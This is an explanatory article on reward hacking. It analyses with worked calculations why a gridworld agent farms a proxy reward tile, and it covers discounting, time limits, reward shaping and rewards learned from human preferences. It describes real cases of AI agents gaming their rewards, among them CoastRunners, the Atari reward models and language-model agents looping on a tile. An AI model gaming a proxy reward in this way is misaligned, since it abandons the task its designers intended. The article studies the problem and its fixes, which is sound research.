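# Why a Gridworld Agent Farms a Proxy Reward Tile Instead of Reaching the Goal

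## The grid, the proxy tile and the goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an *agent*, acts in an environment, receives a number called the *reward* after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. People choose the rule that produces the reward. Often they have no way to reward the result they want, or the agent would almost never receive that reward, so they reward a *proxy*, something that usually accompanies the result. An agent trained this way sometimes collects the proxy reward repeatedly and never achieves the result.

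The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect racing performance closely enough to include the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, which was more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

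Agents in the computer game StarCraft II have behaved much like those in the boat example. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour, including one from Mikayel Samvelyan, who rewarded agents in StarCraft II battles for the damage they did to enemy units. Some of those units regrow their shields, so the agents learned to delay the kill, let the shields recover, and shoot them down again.

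Discussing CoastRunners, Dharna and colleagues point out that if items along a path reappear, an agent rewarded for collecting them can keep earning reward without moving along the path, even though the reward seems like a reasonable way to get it to follow the path. With a different layout of targets, or no lagoon, the boat would probably not have circled. What an agent learns therefore depends on the whole environment as well as the reward rule. A small grid is easier to examine than a racing game because a few lines of rules describe the whole environment.

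### The running example

The circling was possible because the boat race had a place that gave reward repeatedly, a finish that gave reward once and ended the race, and some distance between the two. A 5×5 grid can include all three without the water, the fire or the other boats.

Cell coordinates are (row, column), counted from the top left. The agent starts at (1,1). The *Proxy tile* is at (1,4), three steps along the top row, and the *Goal tile* is at (4,4), three steps below it. At every step the agent takes one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. In training, it receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends on the Proxy tile and 10 for entering the Goal tile, which ends the run. All other steps earn a reward of 0. The example is invented for illustration, and every figure given for it is calculated from these rules, not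 measured.

The shortest routes from the start to the goal take six moves, and there are twenty of them. Only one crosses the tile, going along the top row and then down the fourth column, and the designer has this route in mind. The agent can therefore cross the tile without a detour, but it doesn't need to cross it to reach the goal.

Grids like this are standard teaching material. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) demonstrates the basic algorithms on a grid of the same size, also with a reward of 10 at the goal. That grid gives a reward of −1 for every other step and has no proxy tile.

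The *state* is the information the agent bases its choice on. Here it is the cell the agent is in, so there are 25 states. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state. For example, a policy might include "go right along the top row, then down" or "on the Proxy tile, stay". An *episode* is one run from the start until something ends it.

What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by it once more:

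G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

On the designer's route the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 10. With γ = 1 the return is 11. With γ = 0.9 it is 0.9² × 1 + 0.9⁵ × 10, or 0.81 + 5.90 = 6.71. With γ = 0.5 the tile contributes 0.25 and the goal only 0.31, because the goal's reward, though ten times as large, comes three steps later.

Episodes can end in two ways. Entering the Goal tile causes a *termination*, which means the task is over and no more reward is available. A *timeout* occurs when the episode reaches a step limit that the programmer set for convenience, even though the agent could have earned more reward by continuing. According to *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a standard agent treats a timeout as a termination. An agent that never leaves the Proxy tile never terminates an episode, so only a timeout stops it.

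### How the agent learns

The simplest learner for a world of this size is *tabular Q-learning*. It keeps a table with one number, Q(s,a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. Five actions in 25 cells make 125 entries, of which the goal's five never come into use. All of them can start at zero. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

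Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has landed in, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best entry in the next state. That entry is also an estimate, and updating one estimate from another is called *bootstrapping*.

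Suppose α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent has reached the Proxy tile and chosen "stay" there once already. That first stay raised the entry from 0 to 0.5. It stays again. The reward is 1, the next state is the tile once more, and the best entry there is now 0.5, so

Q(tile, stay) = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5) = 0.975.

The tile is its own next state, so each increase in the entry contributes to the next one. When the agent enters the goal, there is no next state to look at, so the bracket contains only the 10 and the old estimate, and the first successful step down from (3,4) raises that entry from 0 to 5. Because (3,4) is two cells from the tile, this value has to spread back one cell at a time over later visits before it can affect what the agent does on the tile.

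The agent also has to use the table to choose actions while still filling it in. If it always took the action with the highest entry, it would never find out about the others. The usual solution is *ε-greedy* choice, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. As Bista notes, tabular Q-learning converges to the correct values in a finite problem with discounting, provided that the agent explores enough and the learning rate meets certain conditions. An agent might therefore sit on the tile for two different reasons. Sitting there may be the policy with the highest return, in which case better learning will only reinforce the behaviour. Or reaching the goal may give a higher return, but the agent has not learned this because it explored too little or stopped training too soon.

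### Why anyone pays for the tile

The designer rewards the tile as well as the goal because an agent whose table is all zeros moves at random and rarely reaches the goal early on. With five equally likely actions per step, it reaches the goal in the first six steps in 20 cases out of 15,625, or about 1 in 781. It reaches the tile in the first three steps in 1 case out of 125. The tile reward therefore gives the agent early feedback that points along the intended route. This departs from the textbook advice to reward only the goal, for example by rewarding a chess program for winning but not for capturing pieces.

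In a 25-cell grid this hardly matters, because an agent moving at random will reach the goal sooner or later. In larger worlds it can determine whether the agent learns anything. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that the player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a maze and returning it to the surface. Agents win so rarely that rewarding only a win gives them nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly train them on the game's score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 NetHack competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of going for the amulet.

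Researchers call such intermediate payments *shaping rewards*. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explained that they make some objectives easier to learn but can change which policy is optimal. Its example was the CoastRunners boat, for which it said the targets had made circling the optimal policy. OpenAI had reported something somewhat weaker, that circling outscored a normal run of the course. A policy can outscore finishing and still not be the best one available. In the grid, for instance, an agent that knew when the timeout was coming could collect both payments by staying on the tile until three steps before the end and then walking to the goal.

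### Proxy reward, true reward and farming

The reward in the training rules above is the *proxy reward*. The designer also has a *true reward*, a score that expresses what they want and that the agent never receives in training. In the running example, the true reward is 10 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else. Recent experiments also distinguish the two rewards. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), the proxy counts cells that do not look dirty, including those with dirt hidden under a rug, while the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

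*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) says *reward hacking* occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. In the grid, this takes the form of *farming*, where the agent repeatedly collects the Proxy tile's reward instead of finishing. Neither term implies that the agent knows its behaviour is unwanted. The NetHack agents, for example, had no information that camping was unwelcome and maximised the feedback they got.

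Suppose an episode times out after 30 steps and rewards are added up without discounting. The designer's route earns a proxy reward of 11 and a true reward of 10. An agent that walks to the tile and stays there is on it at the end of steps 3 to 30, so it earns a proxy reward of 28 and a true reward of 0. If the timeout is 8 steps instead, staying earns a proxy reward of 6 while finishing still earns 11, so farming does worse by both measures. A learner can still end up farming. Skalse and colleagues point out that not all well-known examples of reward hacking are optimal under the proxy, and that settling on a suboptimal policy is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning.

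Three variants of the example change one rule each.

- **Entry-only tile.** The tile pays 1 only when the agent steps onto it from another cell. Staying earns nothing further, and neither does pushing against the wall above, but stepping off and back on earns 1 every two steps.
- **Once-only tile.** The tile pays 1 on the first visit in each episode and then nothing. The agent's cell no longer reveals whether the tile will pay, so the state needs an extra yes-or-no entry that records whether it already has.
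- **Unpaid goal.** The tile pays as in the original, and entering the goal still ends the episode, but in training it pays nothing. The true reward for it remains 10. All that the agent gets from reaching the goal is an end to its income.

Under the 30-step timeout, again without discounting, the totals come out as follows.

| Behaviour | Original | Entry-only tile | Once-only tile | Unpaid goal | True reward |
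|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the tile, then enter the goal | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Walk to the tile and stay | 28 | 1 | 1 | 28 | 0 |
| Step on and off the tile | 14 | 14 | 1 | 14 | 0 |

If the tile pays only on entry, the agent gains nothing by standing still but can still collect reward by stepping on and off. Of the four versions, only the once-only tile makes reaching the goal the best of these three behaviours. This ranking depends on the 30-step timeout. With a 20-step timeout, stepping on and off earns 9, so reaching the goal is worth more on the entry-only tile.

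## When staying on the tile pays more than finishing

Suppose there is no timeout, so an episode ends only when the agent enters the goal. An agent standing on the Proxy tile then has two plans to compare. If it stays for ever, it receives the tile's payment p at every step, and discounting gives that endless stream a finite value:

p + γp + γ²p + … = p / (1 − γ)

If it leaves for a goal d steps away, it receives a single payment R on the last of those steps, which is worth γ^(d−1) R. Finishing is the better plan when

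γ^(d−1) R > p / (1 − γ)

In the running example, p = 1, R = 10 and d = 3, so the agent should finish only if 10γ²(1 − γ) is greater than 1. This holds when γ is between about 0.41 and 0.87. At lower or higher values, the agent should stay on the tile. The tile lies on a shortest route to the goal, so the agent loses nothing by walking there first, and this comparison is enough to determine its best behavior for the whole episode.

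A patient agent stays on the tile because it values the endless stream of future rewards. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 100 and finishing 9.8, so the goal's reward would have to exceed 102 for finishing to be better. Even at (3,4), one step from the goal, the agent does better to walk back to the tile and stay there, which is worth 99. An agent can also stay because it is short-sighted and discounts the goal heavily. At γ = 0.3, the goal's reward of 10 is worth only 0.9 after two steps of discounting, while the tile's next reward counts in full. Raising γ therefore helps a short-sighted agent but strengthens a patient agent's preference for staying.

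On some grids, staying on the tile gives a higher return than finishing, whatever the discount factor. The product γ²(1 − γ) is largest at γ = 2/3, where it equals 4/27, so with the goal three steps away, finishing can give the higher return only if R is more than 6.75 times p. At ten steps, R must be more than about 26 times p. If the designer kept the rewards of 1 and 10 but moved the goal five steps from the tile, staying would give the higher return at every γ.

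One might expect a compromise, in which the agent collects from the tile for a while and then goes to the goal. Without a clock this is never the best plan. Write S for the value of staying for ever and F for the value of finishing at once. Waiting n steps and then finishing is worth

(1 − γⁿ) S + γⁿ F

which is a weighted average of the two and so can't exceed the larger. At γ = 0.9, for example, S is 10, F is 8.1, and waiting five steps before leaving is worth about 8.9. The reason is that after each stay the agent is in the same cell with the same future ahead of it, so if staying was right a moment ago it is right now. A step limit breaks this argument, because the time left shrinks.

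### Changing what the tile and the goal pay

On the entry-only tile, the agent has to step off and back on, so it earns p every second step, starting with the second. Its discounted return is γp + γ³p + … = γp/(1 − γ²).

| γ | Staying on the original tile | Stepping off and on an entry-only tile | Finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 6.4 |
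| 0.9 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| 0.95 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 49.7 | 9.8 |

With the rule change, finishing has a higher value than farming when γ is between about 0.10 and 0.95, a wider range than before. At γ = 0.9, the agent now finishes instead of farming. At γ = 0.99, the change halves the value of farming, but farming is still worth five times as much as the goal.

A charge of c for every step looks like a natural way to hurry the agent along. Both plans pay it, but the agent that finishes stops paying after d steps. The condition for finishing becomes

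γ^(d−1) R > (p − cγ^d) / (1 − γ)

With a per-step penalty of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, staying is still worth 90 and finishing 9.5. Finishing is worth more only if the penalty exceeds about 0.93 on the original tile, or about 0.41 on the entry-only tile. The penalty must cancel nearly all of the average reward per step from farming. A penalty of 1, the size used in Bista's textbook grid, would be enough here, but only because the tile's reward is also 1.

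When the goal gives no reward, F is zero and staying on the tile gives the higher return at every γ. If the tile gives its reward only once, the agent has nothing left to collect there after the first visit, so finishing gives the higher return at every γ above zero.

These calculations assume that no reward follows the goal. In practice the programmer usually puts the agent back at the start and runs another episode, but a standard learner doesn't count those later rewards when it values entering the goal. If it did, and if it maximised its average reward per step over an endless run, it would finish every time, because the designer's route earns 11 in six steps, or 1.83 per step, against 1 per step for staying. A five-step wait before each restart would make the two plans tie, and any longer wait would make staying better. The better plan therefore depends on how soon the agent can earn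 the goal's reward again, as well as on the size of that reward.

### Three states

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) base their argument in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* on this kind of waiting. They distinguish *terminal goals*, which people want for their own sake, from *instrumental goals*, which people want because they lead to something else. Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". It runs forever, and they judge policies by average reward per step.

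The agent spends most of its time in the *common state*, where the true reward is 0. "Move" takes it from there to the *instrumental goal* with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. At the instrumental goal, the true reward is −1. "Stay" keeps the agent there, and "move" takes it to the *terminal goal*, where the true reward is a large number M. From the terminal goal, it always returns to the common state. Always moving is the best policy by the true reward, and the worst is moving to the instrumental goal and staying there, which gives an average reward of −1.

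Suppose M = 20 and ε = 1/100, and the proxy reward equals the true reward except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20 = 1 instead of −1. Staying at the instrumental goal then earns an average proxy reward of 1 per step. The intended cycle spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one step in each of the other two, so it earns a proxy reward of 1 + 20 = 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy will therefore stay at the instrumental goal, where it earns nearly five times the proxy reward of the intended policy. Its true reward averages −1 per step, compared with about 0.19 for the intended policy.

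With these numbers, any reward above 0.198, just under one percent of M, is enough to keep the agent at the instrumental goal, so a reward of 1 is more than enough. If the agent got out of the common state in fewer than 19 steps on average, a reward of 1 would no longer keep it at the instrumental goal.

Marklund and colleagues then define the general error that this payment illustrates. They give each state a value V\*, the total amount by which the rewards that follow from it under the best policy exceed or fall short of that policy's average. Setting the common state's value to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.6 and the terminal goal 19.8. The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three states and almost the highest value, because the agent there is one step away from collecting M. A proxy r̂ *conflates* reward and value when it is a blend of the two, up to a change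 of scale (c, a positive number) and a constant shift (k):

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*

Here r is the true reward and β (0 < β ≤ 1) is the degree of conflation. In the worked example, β is about 0.10, which is above the threshold of about 0.06 at which the agent would start to stay on the tile.

Their Theorem 1 concerns proxies whose degree of conflation is always at least some fixed positive β\*. If M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward gets a true average of −1, the lowest possible. The proof works whenever ε is below β\*/3 and M is above 9/β\*². For a β\* of 0.1 that means an M above 900, so the example with M = 20 shows that the bounds are far from tight.

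The paper calls this conflation "slight", which could mislead. The value function makes up only a tenth of the blend, but value near a large goal is large. In the example, the blend raises the payment at the instrumental goal from −1 to about 1, a change that is small compared with 20 but not compared with the state's own reward. The theorem is a warning about large, rare rewards, because the larger the reward, the smaller the share of its expected value that is enough to cause the problem when mixed into the reward for the step before it.

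The change in behaviour is also abrupt. A policy's average reward depends only on the share of time it spends in each state, and with ε = 1/100 no policy can spend more than about one percent of its time at the terminal goal. The achievable shares form a flat triangle. Its corners are waiting in the common state forever, staying at the instrumental goal forever, and always moving, and at least one corner is always optimal. As the reward for the instrumental goal rises, the best policy jumps from one corner to another. Similarly, the grid agent has no reason to compromise between staying and finishing.

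From this, Marklund and colleagues draw two conditions that make an environment sensitive to the mistake. The first is that some states give high reward but the agent can't visit them often. The second is that other states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average. The grid meets the first condition in the most extreme way because entering the goal ends the episode. It meets the second because the tile is three steps from the goal, gives no true reward, and can be occupied indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem only for the three-state example and leave a general version to future work. They also expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings.

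### Rewards learned from people's choices

Marklund and colleagues focus more on rewards that a program infers from human choices than on rewards that a designer sets by hand, like the tile's. In a common method, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. The program then looks for a reward function that usually gives the preferred clip the higher total. This method assumes that people judge each clip only by the rewards inside it.

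Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people also consider where a clip leads. In their small grid, a robot should reach a treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. One clip shows a single step and the other shows two, so the shorter clip has the higher total reward, −1 against −2. But a person who thinks the shorter clip ends in a dead end will prefer the longer one. If the person believes that the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right, the preference may reverse. Similarly, someone watching chess will tend to choose clips in which the opponent's queen is captured, even though they only care about winning. Marklund and Van Roy therefore model a person's score for a clip as the rewards inside it plus the value the person expects to follow from its last state.

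The three-state paper analyzes the case where people choose in this way but the program is built as if they don't. Suppose each pair of clips shows two different single steps from the same starting state. The starting state's reward is in both clips and cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states reached. The program fits a reward function to these choices, so it treats that difference in value as a difference in reward. Given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is conflation of degree 1. In the three-state example, with ε = 1/100, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal for any M above about 1.01. With longer clips, the program learns a blend of reward and value.

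An experiment with human teachers gives direct evidence that people reward steps towards a goal in a grid. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train cartoon dogs to walk along a path to a house without trampling a garden. Each person watched 24 single moves and responded to each on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, which the experimenters coded from −1 to +1. The experimenters added up the feedback for a loop of six moves, up the path towards the house and back through the garden to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 teachers, with an average of +1.20. A learner that treated the feedback as reward could keep gaining reward by repeating the loop, despite the punishments along the way.

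Seventeen of the teachers would have made it even easier for such a learner, because they praised the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the door. Walking up and down the path would have earned praise at every step. In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, and the loop was still positive for 24 of them, although some teachers had begun to wean the dog off treats. Ho and colleagues showed that the loops existed, but the dogs followed a script in both experiments, so no learner exploited one. They think the teachers meant their praise as a comment on whether a move was right, and expected the learner to take it that way.

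The best-known case of an agent pursuing a means instead of its goal comes from Atari games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with a reward model, a neural network trained to predict reward from comparisons between short clips. In one test, they froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes in the reward models, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

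In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe how it climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In the conference version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add that a video from the experiment shows that the predicted reward is high as the agent climbs. In Private Eye, the agent walked left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. Ibarz and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and hid the ends of episodes from the agent, so it faced roughly the situation in the last row of the table above. At that discount factor, a constant reward at every step on the ladder is worth a hundred times the reward for one step.

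The ladder fits the theory well, but it is weaker evidence about human judgement than it looks. In most of the experiments, the comparisons came from a program that ranked clips by the real game score and could not anticipate later points. The frozen reward models probably came from those runs, since Ibarz and colleagues picked the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human labels. They explain the behaviour by the reward models' timing, which matched the true score less closely over short intervals and let an agent exploit rewards that arrived slightly too early. The agent would respond the same way whether a rung was rewarded because somebody valued it or because the model was imprecise about when the points came.

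Ibarz and colleagues' runs with human labellers are closer to what Marklund and colleagues have in mind. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Labellers also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This preference created "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. Exploitation persisted only when the feedback was frozen, because labellers still giving feedback could rate the behaviour lower once it became common.

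Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment begins with the patient holding off a compulsion for perhaps a minute and builds up to longer periods. If the system learns from professional transcripts to treat short abstentions as rewarding, and cured patients stop coming, it gets the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever. They concede that a provider would notice and patch this behaviour, but the patched system might then repeat some other intermediate step.

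### Does rewarding progress only speed up learning?

Rewarding the states people consider promising can give the agent earlier feedback and teach it to do the task more or less as they would. Marklund and colleagues show that this isn't true in general, using a three-state example in which the agent ends up with the worst possible policy. The example doesn't establish how often it is true, and the grid already provides several cases where it is. Rewarding the tile is harmless if γ lies inside the range where finishing earns a higher return, if the tile gives its reward only once, or if the agent counts the reward it will earn after a quick restart. In each of these cases, the agent can't earn more by circling back to the tile than by going on to the goal.

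Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examined a progress reward that is safe for any γ. The *optimal advantage* of an action is the value of taking it and acting optimally afterwards, minus the value of acting optimally from the start. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. An agent rewarded with this advantage can therefore never total more than 0, and it reaches 0 only by choosing a best action every time. The optimal policies stay the same, and the agent learns at once whether a move was good. Knox and colleagues call such a reward "highly shaped" and show that it is a case of potential-based shaping.

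Rewarding the advantage and rewarding the value both favour progress towards the goal, but only the advantage penalises the agent for staying on the tile. With γ = 0.9 and only the true reward of 10 at the goal counted, the tile has a value of 8.1 because it is three steps from the goal. Staying for one step before heading to the goal yields 7.29, so staying has an advantage of −0.81, while stepping towards the goal has an advantage of 0. An agent that stayed forever would receive a discounted total of −8.1. If the reward were the value itself, the same agent would receive 8.1 for every step on the tile, and 10 for every step in a cell next to the goal.

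Whether a reward learned from people does harm depends partly on what their choices express. If they compare actions with the best available action, as Knox and colleagues believe, the program learns something like the advantage, which may be why the common method works as well as it does. If they respond to how promising the final state looks, it learns something like the value. The path-praising teachers gave this second kind of feedback, while about as many teachers in that experiment rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Even the latter feedback was not a true advantage, because it gave correct moves a positive reward where the advantage would have given 0, and that was enough for the program to earn a net reward by looping through the garden.

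Small errors can undo the guarantee in the same way. Suppose the learned advantages on the tile are 0.2 for stepping down and 0.1 for staying, and the rest are correct. An agent that takes the action with the higher advantage still steps down. An agent that treats the advantages as reward and adds them up gets 0.2 for leaving and, at γ = 0.9, a total of 1 for staying forever. Knox and colleagues found that errors make these two agents behave differently only if the highest learned advantage in some state is not 0, and that the damage then depends on the highest-reward loop in the environment.

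## How timeouts change the incentive and the learning

The comparison between staying and finishing has so far mostly assumed that only the goal ends an episode, but nearly every training run also has a step limit. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes a library that connects learning programs to environments and by default wraps each environment in a component for setting such a limit. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* says that limits stop an agent from wandering in circles forever.

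A time limit by itself makes farming less valuable, because without one the agent could collect the tile's reward indefinitely. The limit can still look like a cause of farming, because an agent that reaches the goal on step 6 of a 50-step episode gives up 44 steps in which it could have collected that reward. The outcome also depends on whether the agent can see the clock and on how its learning rule treats the time after the limit.

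### Short limits and long limits

Suppose an agent is on the tile with T steps left, and rewards are not discounted. Staying until the timeout earns T, and finishing immediately earns 10. An agent without a clock can't tell these steps apart, so it must follow the same rule at each one. If that rule is a single fixed action, the agent should finish when T is 8, which earns 10 instead of 8, and stay when T is 50, which earns 50 instead of 10.

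The agent takes three steps to reach the tile, so these cases correspond to episodes of 11 and 53 steps. With fewer than 6 steps, the agent can't reach the goal. Finishing is better with a limit of 6 to 12 steps, the two options tie at 13, and staying is better with any longer limit. On the entry-only tile, finishing is better until T reaches 20.

With discounting, finishing remains better than farming under longer time limits. Farming becomes better at T = 11 if γ is 0.99, and at T = 16 if γ is 0.9. When γ is between about 0.41 and 0.87, finishing is better even without a limit, so this agent won't farm under any limit that gives it time to reach the goal.

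Choosing at random between staying and leaving does slightly better than always taking the same action. With T = 8 and no discounting, an agent that stays with probability 2/3 at each step, and otherwise sets off for the goal, earns about 11.0 on average, though in about 9 percent of episodes it leaves too late to reach the goal. A short limit therefore discourages long farming but still leaves some reason to linger.

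Farming also becomes more attractive with longer episodes in tasks that have no grid. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to complete long visual tasks made up of subgoals, and analysed a reward that credits each completed subgoal again at every later step. The paper compares a run that immediately completes every subgoal except the final answer, and never answers, with a run that progresses steadily and finishes on the last step. With five equal subgoals and 32 steps, the action limit in the experiments, the first run earns 25.6 and the second 16.5. The gap grows linearly with the number of steps.

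The comparison is between a fast run that never finishes and a slow one that does. A fast run that waited and answered on the last step would earn 25.8, so the reward encourages delay more than failure. In the experiments, rewarding each gain in progress only once, rather than repeatedly, raised the share of fully completed tasks by 3.2 percentage points.

Some grids have no finish, so an episode ends only at the step limit. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) capped a boat-race grid at 50 steps. The language models they trained on it learned to step on and off one reward tile instead of completing laps.

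### An agent with a clock

A *time-aware agent* receives the number of steps left as part of its input. With T steps left and no discounting, it can stay on the tile until three steps remain and then walk to the goal, earning T − 3 plus 10, or T + 7 in total. That is 15 with 8 steps left and 57 with 50, more than it would earn by staying to the end or going straight to the goal.

The clock therefore has opposite effects under short and long limits. With 8 steps left, it makes an agent that would otherwise have finished at once wait for five steps, while with 50 steps left, it makes an agent that would otherwise have stayed on the tile reach the goal. Discounting removes the reason to wait when γ is between 0.41 and 0.87, because waiting then reduces the discounted value of the goal's reward by more than the tile's reward adds.

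In the 30-step version of the example, the time-aware agent earns a proxy reward of 35, compared with 28 for staying and 11 for the designer's route. It spends 25 of its 30 steps on the tile but still reaches the goal in every episode, so its completion rate is 100 percent and its true reward is 10, the same as on the designer's route. By the definition of Skalse and colleagues, this isn't reward hacking, because the agent gets the maximum true reward. A designer who wanted the agent to arrive quickly would have to include speed in the true reward, or at least check episode lengths. If reaching the goal earns no reward in training, the time limit gives the agent no reason to leave the tile, so it stays until the timeout.

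Leaving at the last moment is also risky. If the agent picks one action in ten at random from the five available, it takes a wrong action on 8 percent of its steps, so it completes the three-step walk without a mistake only 78 percent of the time. An agent that has learned about such risks leaves earlier. For instance, if one attempted move in ten fails and leaves the agent in place, the agent should set off with four steps left instead of three.

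*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, by Fabio Pardo and three colleagues at Imperial College London, gives a small example of why an agent may need to observe the time remaining. In the "Last Moment" problem, the agent starts in state A, where staying earns nothing and jumping to state B earns 1. It can't leave B, and each further step there earns −1. The best plan is to stay in A and jump on the last step. With a limit of five steps, that plan earns 1, while jumping immediately earns −3. An agent that can't observe the time remaining doesn't know when to jump, so the best it can do is stay in A and earn nothing.

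In a second problem, "Queue of Cars", the agent starts nine places from an exit and earns 1 only for reaching it. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 percent of the time but carries a 10 percent chance of a crash that ends the episode. The time-aware agent learned to choose between the two actions based on its position and the time left, while agents without a clock learned various fixed mixtures of the two that did less well.

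Pardo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of agent on 19 simulated control tasks, mostly robots, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Knowing the time left significantly improved performance and stability. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward, the time-aware agent hopped efficiently and then threw itself forward just before the limit. Like the grid agent's move off the tile with three steps to go, this final move made sense only because the episode was about to end.

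### When different amounts of time look the same

An agent without a clock can't distinguish being on the tile with eight steps left from being there with one step left, even though staying leads to more reward in the first case and to the timeout in the second. Pardo and colleagues describe this as a form of *state aliasing*, in which different situations look identical to the agent. The agent can only treat the timeout as random, and how likely it seems in a given cell depends on the agent's own behavior. If the agent spends a whole episode of T steps in one cell, it finds that staying there ends the episode one time in T, but if it always moves away from that cell, it never sees the episode end there.

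On the tile, this can keep the learner from settling on either plan. Take γ = 0.99 and eight steps left on arrival, and suppose the learner treats a timeout as the end of all reward. In an episode spent staying, seven of the eight updates add the discounted value of being on the tile again, and the last does not. The estimate V for staying therefore approaches the solution of

V = 1 + (7/8) × 0.99 × V

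which is about 7.5. The actual discounted reward from eight stays is 7.7. Both are below the 9.8 that finishing is worth, so the agent begins to finish.

Once the agent finishes regularly, it no longer times out on the tile. When exploration next makes it stay for a step, the update adds the value of finishing afterwards, so the target for staying is 1 + 0.99 × 9.8, or 10.7, which is more than the 9.8 for finishing immediately. After enough such steps, the agent prefers to stay, times out again, and lowers its estimate of the value of staying. An agent using tabular Q-learning without a clock would therefore return to the tile from time to time, more often if it explores more. This happens whenever staying forever would be worth more than finishing, but the time limit is short enough to make finishing better.

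Pardo and colleagues demonstrated a related error in their "Two-Goal Gridworld". The goal in one corner of the grid gives a reward of 50, and the goal in the opposite corner gives 20. The agent starts in a random cell and receives −1 for each move and 0 for staying in place. An episode ends after three steps or when the agent reaches a goal. They trained tabular Q-learning with random actions and γ = 0.99 until its estimates stopped changing.

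The time-aware agent used a separate table for each time step. It learned to go to the nearest goal when it had enough time and to stay in place otherwise, which is the best policy. The agent without a clock always set off for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach in time.

The reason lies in how value spreads back from the goals. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49, the 50 minus the cost of the move. In cells further away, the agent has one, two or three steps left. Two times in three, the update adds the discounted value of the next cell, and one time in three the episode has just ended. The value of such a cell is therefore

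v(s) = −1 + (2/3) × 0.99 × (value of the best neighbouring cell)

This gives values of about 31 at two cells from the goal, 20 at three and 12 at four. An agent four cells away can't reach the goal within three steps and can only lose reward by moving, but its table still lists a value of 12.

A learner that updates from the full return at the end of each episode, without bootstrapping, avoids this leak. Pardo and colleagues point out that it would still fail on problems where the agent must know how much time remains, such as the Last Moment problem.

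The closest result to farming was on Hopper, which gives a small bonus for every step the robot stays upright. With γ = 1, the agent without a clock learned to actively hold its position and collect at least that bonus. The time-aware agent learned to jump forward under the same reward, so standing still was not the best response to it. The clockless agent's learning was very unstable at this discount factor, and it seems to have got stuck on standing still during training.

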